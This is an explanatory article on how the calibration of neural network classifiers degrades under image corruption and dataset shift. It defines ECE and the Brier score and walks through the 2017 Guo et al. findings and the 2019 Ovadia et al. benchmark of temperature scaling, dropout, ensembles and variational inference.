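# How neural network calibration degrades under corruption and dataset shift

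## What calibration is and why it can fail when the data change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Classifiers built on neural networks usually also give each class a probability. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the classifier is right. If a calibrated classifier labels a thousand photographs, each with a probability of 80%, about 800 of the labels are correct. The idea is older than neural networks and comes from the study of forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

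People use a network's probabilities to decide when to rely on its answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that should pass the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Neither arrangement works if the network assigns 99% confidence to answers that are wrong a third of the time.

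Both systems also have to work on data that differ from their training data. This difference is called dataset shift, provided the true label is still one of the known classes. Fog, a new camera or a different hospital can all cause it. Since 2019 researchers have measured how such shifts affect calibration, and understanding their measurements requires a few definitions.

### Confidence, calibration and the reliability diagram

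A network that chooses among $K$ classes ends in $K$ numbers, which a function called the softmax turns into positive probabilities that add up to one. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the confidence. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true class. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

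$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Where confidence is higher than accuracy the model is overconfident, and where it is lower the model is underconfident.

This definition covers only the class the network picks. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance spread over other conditions. A doctor would want the 10% to be accurate too. Stricter definitions cover the other classes, but checking them takes many test examples per class, so researchers usually measure only the predicted class.

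A finite test set almost never holds two predictions with exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the equation directly. The usual workaround is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated model has every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend, in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, printing a histogram of the confidences beside the diagram.

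### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of correct predictions in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Zero is perfect. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 images in three bins:

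| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Weight × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075, which many papers would print as 7.5%.

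ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed calibration gap is mean confidence over the whole test set minus overall accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence. In the table, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.755, so the signed gap is +0.055. This is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in one bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two.

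The signed gap can never be larger than the ECE. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\geq\; \Bigl| \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \bigl( \mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m) \bigr) \Bigr| \;=\; \bigl| \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \bigr|.$$

The two sides are equal when every bin's gap has the same sign. If accuracy in the lowest bin of the table were 0.50 instead of 0.60, all three bins would be overconfident and both sides would be 0.075. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that replacing a model's outputs with their bin averages never raises the calibration error; using a single bin is the extreme case. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.065 and 0.010 in the table. Their sum is the ECE and their difference is the signed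 gap.

Under dataset shift, a calibrated model's ECE must rise if its accuracy falls and its mean confidence does not, because ECE is at least the gap between the two. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is right on 90% of clean images, but on blurred images its accuracy drops to 70% while its mean confidence drops only to 0.88. Its ECE on the blurred images is then at least 0.18, whatever the bins.

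If a model is already miscalibrated, with an ECE of $e$, and its accuracy falls by $d$ while its mean confidence stays the same, its new ECE is at least $d - e$. Its ECE must therefore rise if $d > 2e$. If the drop is smaller, an underconfident model can become better calibrated, because its accuracy moves closer to its confidence.

### Calibration is an average over one data source

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a particular collection of inputs. A network that is calibrated on one collection may therefore not be calibrated on another, even though its weights and its output for each input stay the same.

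Suppose 90% of the training images are clear and 10% are foggy, and a model outputs a confidence of 0.90 on every image. It is right on 94% of the clear images and 54% of the foggy ones. Test images with the same mix give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Now let the weather change. With half the images foggy, accuracy is 0.74 and the gap is 0.16. With fog in all of them, accuracy is 0.54 and the gap is 0.36. In general, if a share $q$ of the images is foggy, the gap is $0.40q - 0.04$. It happens to be zero at $q = 0.1$, and on a run of entirely clear days the model is slightly underconfident. (There is only one confidence value here, so the ECE is just the size of the gap.)

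The ECE and reliability diagram computed on the original data don't show whether inputs with the same confidence score have different true probabilities. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of people of whom 60% have cancer. The group could still contain one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do. They call the error caused by this spread of true probabilities the grouping loss.

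They also looked for this loss in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, but most of the networks had a lot on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, toys or tattoos. After recalibration, the confidence of one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, matched its accuracy on average, but the network was still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. The method gives only a lower bound on the loss, so the near-zero result on ordinary photographs is weaker evidence than the positive result on ImageNet-R.

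Calibration can also differ between groups in ordinary survey data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, across twelve groups of respondents divided by ethnicity and education. Mean confidence ranges only from 0.559 to 0.582, while accuracy ranges from 0.443 to 0.548 and the signed gap from 0.017 to 0.116. The same model would therefore have a different overall gap on a survey with a different mix of these groups.

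By contrast, a model that makes the same predictions but outputs a confidence of 0.94 on the clear images and 0.54 on the foggy ones stays calibrated for any mix of the two. When half the images are foggy, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.74. When all of them are foggy, both are 0.54.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, but not the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$. Pampari and Ermon (2020) state in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that a model that has learned the true $P(Y \mid X)$ is calibrated before and after such a shift. Each input on which the model's confidence is $p$ has probability $p$ of being classified correctly, so their average accuracy is $p$ however often each one occurs.

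Real networks learn from limited data and do not reach this ideal. Pampari and Ermon trained a small network on synthetic two-class data and then recalibrated it on held-out data from the same source. Of the source points that the model gave a 0.7–0.8 probability of being positive, 70–80% were positive. After the inputs shifted, nearly 100% of the points in that range were positive. The model now gave the correct class too little probability, the opposite of the error in the foggy example, so covariate shift does not always produce overconfidence.

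A model can stay calibrated when the mix of inputs changes, even if it doesn't have the exact probability for every input. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), a predictor that is calibrated separately within a rich enough family of groups remains calibrated under covariate shift. For the foggy images, calibration within the clear group and the foggy group is enough if only the ratio between them changes. It is not enough if the fog is thicker than any in the training set, because reweighting the training images cannot represent images that were not among them.

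Label shift, a change in how common the classes are, can make even the true probabilities for the original data wrong for the new data. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill. In a screening program where one person in ten is ill, the chance is 31%, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible predictor for the original data needs a correction under label shift. Bayes' rule gives the correction if one knows the original probabilities and how much the class frequencies have changed, but in practice one has to estimate both.

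### A low ECE can hide useless predictions

Kumar and colleagues describe a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set that is half cats and half dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless. For any classifier, replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy reduces the ECE to zero. The model in the foggy example in effect does this. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that this replacement does not change the predicted classes, so readers cannot detect it in a paper that reports only accuracy and ECE. Many papers report mainly those two metrics.

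The Brier score is the usual safeguard. For one input it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability given to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.14 if the true class is the one at 0.7, and 1.14 if it is the one at 0.2. The score for a test set is the average, and lower is better. In expectation only the true probabilities achieve the minimum, so a constant confidence gains nothing.

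We can apply the same squared distance to whether each prediction was right. *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) splits the result into the variance of the errors, minus sharpness (how much the real error rate varies between different confidence values), plus the calibration error. On the original mix of clear and foggy images, the variance is 0.090. The model that always outputs 0.90 has zero sharpness and zero calibration error, so it scores 0.090. The model that outputs 0.94 and 0.54 also has zero calibration error, but its sharpness is 0.0144, so it scores 0.0756. ECE is zero for both models on this mix and differs between them only when the share of foggy images increases.

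The Brier score has a different weakness. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) notes that it measures both calibration and how well the model fits the data. A classifier with a score of 0.15 might be doing as well as possible on a noisy problem or, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues observe, might have poor probabilities on an easy one. Under shift, a rising Brier score may reflect lost accuracy, lost calibration or both, so it is worth reading alongside the ECE.

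### Why ECE values from different studies do not compare

The formula for ECE does not specify the number of bins or where their edges go, and studies choose differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with an equal number of predictions in each (equal mass). The choice affects two opposing errors.

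Wide bins understate miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured what error was left. With 15 bins it came to about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the real figure was at least twice that. (Their main measure squares the gaps, but they report the same pattern for ECE.)

ECE overstates miscalibration when bins are small, because accuracy in a small bin is noisy and ECE counts every deviation as an error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.8, the measured accuracy differs from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average, by chance. With 400 predictions in the bin, roughly what Minderer and colleagues had on ImageNet, the average difference is about 0.016.

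The noise also depends on accuracy and is largest when the model is right about half the time. In a bin of 400 predictions from a calibrated model, the average chance deviation goes from about 0.009 at 95% accuracy to 0.020 at 50%. Because shift lowers accuracy, the measured ECE can rise a little on corrupted images even if calibration is intact, though by far less than the 0.16 or 0.36 of the foggy example. Minderer and colleagues found that the effect was enough to reverse a conclusion. Among one family of networks, the more accurate ones had either higher or lower ECE than the others, depending on the number of bins.

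Equal-mass bins help somewhat. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked several recalibration methods by calibration error, using different numbers of bins. The rankings had a mean correlation of 0.59 when the bins were equal-mass and 0.37 when they were evenly spaced, so the order of the methods still changed fairly often with equal-mass bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass bins are generally less biased, but that the best number of bins depends on the size of the test set, so no fixed number suits every test set. More recently, Berta and colleagues used real classifiers to build test problems with a known true calibration error. Most of the estimators that fit their bins or curves to the evaluation data overestimated this error in 69–98% of trials.

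ECE depends on the bins and the number of test images, so an ECE of 0.03 in one paper and 0.05 in another may not mean that the first model is better calibrated. Comparisons within a study that uses the same bins and number of images are much safer, as long as the differences are large. The signed gap between average confidence and accuracy needs no bins, and with 10,000 test images its sampling error is roughly 0.005 or less.

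### The 2017 finding

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks were no longer well calibrated, and most later work on calibration, including the work on shift, starts from their paper.

Their clearest comparison was on CIFAR-100, a set of small color images in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, got 44.9% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet from 2016 got only 27.8% wrong but had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it overconfidence. Across 19 pairs of network and dataset, covering images and text, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, but it was below 1% on two easy datasets with error rates of 2–3%. All of these results were in-distribution, meaning that the test data came from the same source as the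 training data, with no corruption added.

The experiments linked miscalibration to common choices in modern network design. ECE grew with depth and width, and also when the researchers added batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training) or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that any of these caused the miscalibration, but they proposed a mechanism. Training minimizes a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and the extra confidence carries over to test images it gets wrong. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test loss rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

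The finding does not hold for all later models. Minderer and colleagues found that several image models from around 2020 were both more accurate and better calibrated. Mucsányi and colleagues caution against treating the LeNet–ResNet comparison as a general law, since other ResNets usually do well on calibration benchmarks.

Guo and colleagues also offered a remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a single number before the softmax. It cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The number is chosen on held-out data, and the method assumes that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when that assumption fails and found that methods of this kind are not enough to keep networks well calibrated.

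## The 2019 benchmark of uncertainty methods under increasing shift

Ovadia and colleagues, a team at Google Research and DeepMind, compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network. They trained every network on clean data, then shifted the test data increasingly far from it and measured accuracy, ECE and Brier score at each step. Almost any classifier loses accuracy under shift, so they looked for a method whose confidence falls as fast as its accuracy, keeping its calibration error about the same as on clean data. No method fully achieved this, though some came much closer than others. The team also published the networks' predictions, which later researchers have reused.

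### The shifted test sets

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of corrupted images, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by running image-processing programs over ImageNet's validation photographs. The 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). They imitate flaws in real pictures, such as the Gaussian noise that appears in low light and the motion blur caused by quick camera movement. The programs add random variation where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

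Each corruption comes in five severities. The damage can be negligible at severity 1 and can make the object hard to recognize at severity 5. The corruption changes the image but not its label, so these images fit the definition of dataset shift. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because it would make a network seem more robust to unforeseen corruptions than it is. They supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use while developing a method. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, including Gaussian blur from the extra set, at five severities each, which gave them 80 corrupted copies of each test set.

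The original paper measured only errors. Its main finding was that newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer mistakes in general. The extra error caused by corruption hardly changed between AlexNet in 2012 and the ResNets of 2015.

Ovadia and colleagues also shifted three other kinds of data:

| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet, a small convolutional network | rotating the digit, or sliding it sideways |
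| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities |
| Criteo, online ads | 3 hidden layers | replacing features with random values |
| 20 Newsgroups, online posts | one recurrent layer of 32 units | posts from newsgroups absent from training |

These are small networks from 2019, trained from scratch. The numbers below describe networks of this kind, so newer image architectures need their own tests on ImageNet-C.

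The ad data contain 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the network predicts whether the user clicked. To create a shift, the benchmark replaced each categorical value with a random one with some probability, and raised that probability in steps. This roughly imitates an online service in which categories appear and disappear.

In the text task, the network learned to sort posts into ten of the twenty newsgroups, and the "shifted" posts came from the other ten. None of the network's ten classes is correct for these posts, so they are out-of-distribution inputs in the terms used here, and their calibration error can't be computed. The team could check only whether the network became less certain.

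For all data sets except ImageNet, the team tuned settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate to maximise the likelihood of held-out clean data. They did not tune on the shifted data, which is the right procedure for a benchmark of unexpected shifts.

### How each method produces its probabilities

The baseline is the plain softmax. If $z_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, called a logit, the probability of that class is

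$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

**Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature $T$. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at $T = 1$, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at $T = 2$. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true class. Fitting this one parameter takes a fraction of a second.

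In their experiments on clean data, the method also worked on the two image sets of this benchmark, reducing the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.83% and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, multiplies the logits by a full matrix. On CIFAR-100 it has about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 held-out images, and it overfitted so badly that the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet rose from 16.53% to 25.49%.

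Temperature scaling is weak under shift because $T$ is fixed. Suppose a two-class network gives every clean image a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 90% of them. A temperature of 1.34 calibrates the network by lowering its confidence to 0.90. On blurred images, the network's raw confidence is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.70. The same temperature lowers the confidence to 0.82, so the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12. Closing the gap would require a temperature of about 2.35, which can't be determined from the clean images.

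**Monte Carlo dropout** starts from dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally switch all the units back on once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the results:

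$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s),$$

where $w_s$ is the network's weights with the $s$-th random selection of units removed. Their argument for this is Bayesian. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and a good prediction should average over all of them instead of relying on one. They showed that training with dropout approximately does this for a particular probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 300 on MNIST.

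A **deep ensemble** averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that share a design and training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train each network from different random starting weights and show it the examples in a different random order. Older ensemble methods usually train each member on a random resample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this hurt neural networks, probably because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommend five networks by default, and Ovadia and colleagues used ten.

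Averaging has a simple effect on confidence. Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.6 and 0.4, so the pair has a confidence of 0.6, although its members had confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. In general, if $p_{s,k}$ is the probability that network $s$ gives to class $k$,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_{s,k} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \max_k p_{s,k},$$

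because no network gives any class more than its own highest probability. The two sides are equal when all the networks favor the same class. An average is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident only on inputs where they disagree about the answer. If they disagree more on corrupted images, confidence falls where accuracy falls. The same applies to the passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

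**Stochastic variational inference** replaces each weight by a probability distribution. Bayes' rule says which weights $w$ are plausible after seeing the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, a distribution chosen before training. The integral runs over every possible setting of all the weights, so nobody can compute it for a real network. The method instead looks for the best approximation among simple distributions $q(w)$, in which each weight has its own independent bell curve with a mean and a width. Training minimises

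$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr].$$

The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior and penalises bell curves that are narrower than the data justify. The prediction is the average of the probabilities from several networks, each with weights drawn from $q$. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced an efficient way to train such a network with ordinary gradient methods.

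Variational inference was awkward to apply to deep networks. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block variational, removed batch normalization, changed the activation function and carefully tuned the initial values. These changes may explain part of the difference between its results and those of the other networks. The researchers did not get variational inference to work on ImageNet.

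The **last-layer variants** apply dropout or variational inference only to the final layer. An input goes through the rest of the network once, and only the final layer is run repeatedly, which takes little compute. Both assume that most of the important uncertainty is in the final layer.

### What the methods cost

Ovadia and colleagues list the resources each method needs relative to one ordinary network. The table below gives the number of passes they used on images.

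| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Temperature scaling | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Last-layer dropout | 1 pass, and 127 more of the last layer | 1 network |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1 pass, and 127 more of the last layer | 1 network, and a second copy of the last layer |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 128 passes | 1 network |
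| Variational inference | 128 passes | 2 networks |
| Ensemble | 10 passes | 10 networks |

Temperature scaling also needs one run over the held-out data to fit $T$. An ensemble takes ten times the training and storage of a single network, but at prediction time the dropout network in this benchmark did almost thirteen times as much computation as the ensemble. The dropout network didn't need that many passes, because the gains on CIFAR-10 were small after the first five.

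### Results on corrupted images

The paper's appendix gives the quartiles of each method's ECE over the corrupted copies of the test set. A 75th percentile of 0.288 means that the ECE was about 0.288 or higher on a quarter of the copies.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 25th percentile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, 25th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
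|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
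| Last-layer variational | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

The percentiles weight every corrupted copy equally, so severe frost counts as much as a slight change in brightness. They describe this collection of corruptions rather than the conditions in which a camera is ordinarily used.

Temperature scaling improved calibration on both data sets, even for badly corrupted images. The improvement shrank as the images got worse, as one would expect from a fixed temperature fitted on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half, but the 75th percentile by only a bit more than a third, from 0.288 to 0.180.

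Ensembles did best where calibration was hardest. Their 75th percentile ECE on ImageNet, 0.053, is lower than the plain network's 25th percentile. They were also the most accurate method under shift. On the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions, their ECE was slightly higher, at 0.031, than that of temperature scaling (0.022) and dropout (0.021). Averaging may have lowered confidence too much there, but the table can't confirm this because ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

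The results by severity come from Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, who computed them from the published predictions. For the plain CIFAR-10 network, the mean ECE over the 16 corruption types was:

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ECE | 4.6% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |

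Even the mildest corruptions doubled the calibration error, and the strongest raised it to almost seven times the clean value.

Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout was consistently better than temperature scaling. This claim fits the medians in the quartile table but is too strong for the worst corruptions. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10, Krishnan and Tickoo report a mean ECE of 0.161 for the ensemble, 0.199 for temperature scaling, 0.241 for dropout and 0.315 for the plain network. On ImageNet at severity 5, dropout was only slightly better than temperature scaling (0.153 against 0.160), and the ensemble was much better than both at 0.088.

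The Brier score adds another qualification. The median Brier score on corrupted ImageNet was 0.667 for ensembles, 0.726 for temperature scaling, 0.733 for the plain network and 0.754 for dropout. Dropout was therefore much better calibrated than the plain network but had slightly worse probabilities overall, and the 25th and 75th percentiles show the same order. Dropout must have lost some accuracy or some ability to separate easy images from hard ones. On CIFAR-10 it had no such problem, with a median of 0.349 against 0.425 for the plain network and 0.299 for the ensemble. (The formula in the paper divides the Brier score by the number of classes. On ImageNet such a score could never exceed 0.002, so the tables must contain the undivided sum.)

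The appendix also gives negative log-likelihoods, but for CIFAR-10 the quartiles are in reverse order, with the largest value in the row for the 25th percentile, so ECE and the Brier score are safer to rely on.

On CIFAR-10, both last-layer variants had a slightly higher median ECE than the plain network. According to the paper's text, both did worse than the plain network on shifted data, but last-layer dropout did better on ImageNet, where its median ECE of 0.071 matched temperature scaling and was well below the plain network's 0.102.

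Krishnan and Tickoo got full variational inference to work on ImageNet. They started from an ordinary trained ResNet-50, centered the prior for each weight on its trained value, and set the initial width of each weight's Gaussian to half the weight's magnitude. At severity 5 the mean ECE was 0.119, better than dropout and worse than the ensemble. They then added a training penalty for predictions that are confident and wrong or uncertain and right, which reduced the ECE to 0.054. That last figure deserves a little more caution than the rest because they designed the method themselves and tested it against other people's baselines.

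The benchmark also tested whether corrupted images could be detected from the entropy of the networks' predicted probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. For CIFAR-10 under the strongest Gaussian blur, a randomly chosen blurred image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one 92.4% of the time with the plain network, 90.7% with the ensemble and 87.6% with dropout. On ImageNet the order was reversed, with 93.4% for the plain network, 95.5% for the ensemble and 96.4% for dropout. A method with better calibrated confidence therefore does not always detect shift better.

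### Ad clicks and text

Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the shifted ad data. The median ECE over the shifted copies was 0.097 for the plain network and 0.113 with temperature scaling, and the other two quartiles were also higher. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this. If the network was slightly underconfident on the held-out data, temperature scaling would have raised its confidence, and its predictions would then have been wrong more often under shift than the higher confidence implied.

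Ensembles gained nothing on ECE either, with a median of 0.100. Dropout had the lowest at 0.085. The Brier scores tell a more favorable story for ensembles:

| Method | Median ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.097 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.100 | 0.366 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.100 | 0.379 |
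| Last-layer variational | 0.127 | 0.396 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 0.512 |

About a quarter of the ads in the data got a click. Predicting a 25% chance of a click for every ad would give a Brier score of about 0.375. At the median shift, the plain network already scored slightly worse than this, while the ensemble scored slightly better. Dropout outperformed the ensemble once the team randomised more than 60% of the categorical values.

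Ovadia and colleagues also split the Brier score into its parts. Ensembles did better than the other methods over most of the range of shifts on the part that measures calibration, but their ECE, which measures calibration on the same predictions, was only average. The part that measures how well a method separates likely clicks from unlikely ones worsened faster for ensembles than for any other method.

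The figures for variational inference are the same in all three quartiles, so the shift had no effect on them. They are about what one would get by predicting "no click" with near certainty for every ad. The network apparently learned nothing from the features, and the team left variational inference out of their plots.

On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble consistently gave less confident predictions for unfamiliar groups than for familiar ones. Temperature scaling did not increase uncertainty much, and the last-layer variants made more confident mistakes than the plain network. A similar test used bacterial DNA, with ten known classes and sixty unknown ones. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

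### Larger networks, smaller ensembles and the digits

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, and this extra capacity might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with and without dropout. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium and strong shift. This is some evidence against the capacity explanation, but doubling the filters multiplies the weights by only about four, and the team tried just one larger size. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, later disputed the conclusion using a much larger collection of networks.

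On images with Gaussian blur, the ensemble's Brier score kept improving up to 50 networks, but most of the gain came from the first five. Five networks are therefore enough. Using five instead of ten halves the resource requirements in the table above and matches the default that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested. More passes also improved Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, up to about five, but made little difference to the last-layer variants.

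The benchmark also showed that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Abe and colleagues later found the same for single networks, whose ECE on ordinary test images had little correlation with their ECE under shift. A related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy did correlate, so the weak correlation may partly be a property of ECE.

The ranking of methods was mostly similar across the data sets, except on MNIST. There, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean test data, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. It was less confident in general and much less often confident and wrong. Many papers on uncertainty had used MNIST as their main test, but Ovadia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about other data from it. Variational inference did worse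 than both ensembles and dropout on CIFAR-10 and was by far the worst method on the ad data.

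## Newer image models on ImageNet's shifted test sets

The 2019 benchmark tested only one network on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. Newer image classifiers have different architectures, most are first trained on a much larger collection of photographs (pretraining), and their training includes more techniques that stop a network from fitting its labels too closely (regularization). In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of such networks under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner did the same for later models in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025). Both teams found that the newest networks of their day lost less calibration under shift than older ones. Hekler and colleagues also found some whose calibration improved as the images got worse, largely because it was poor on clean images.

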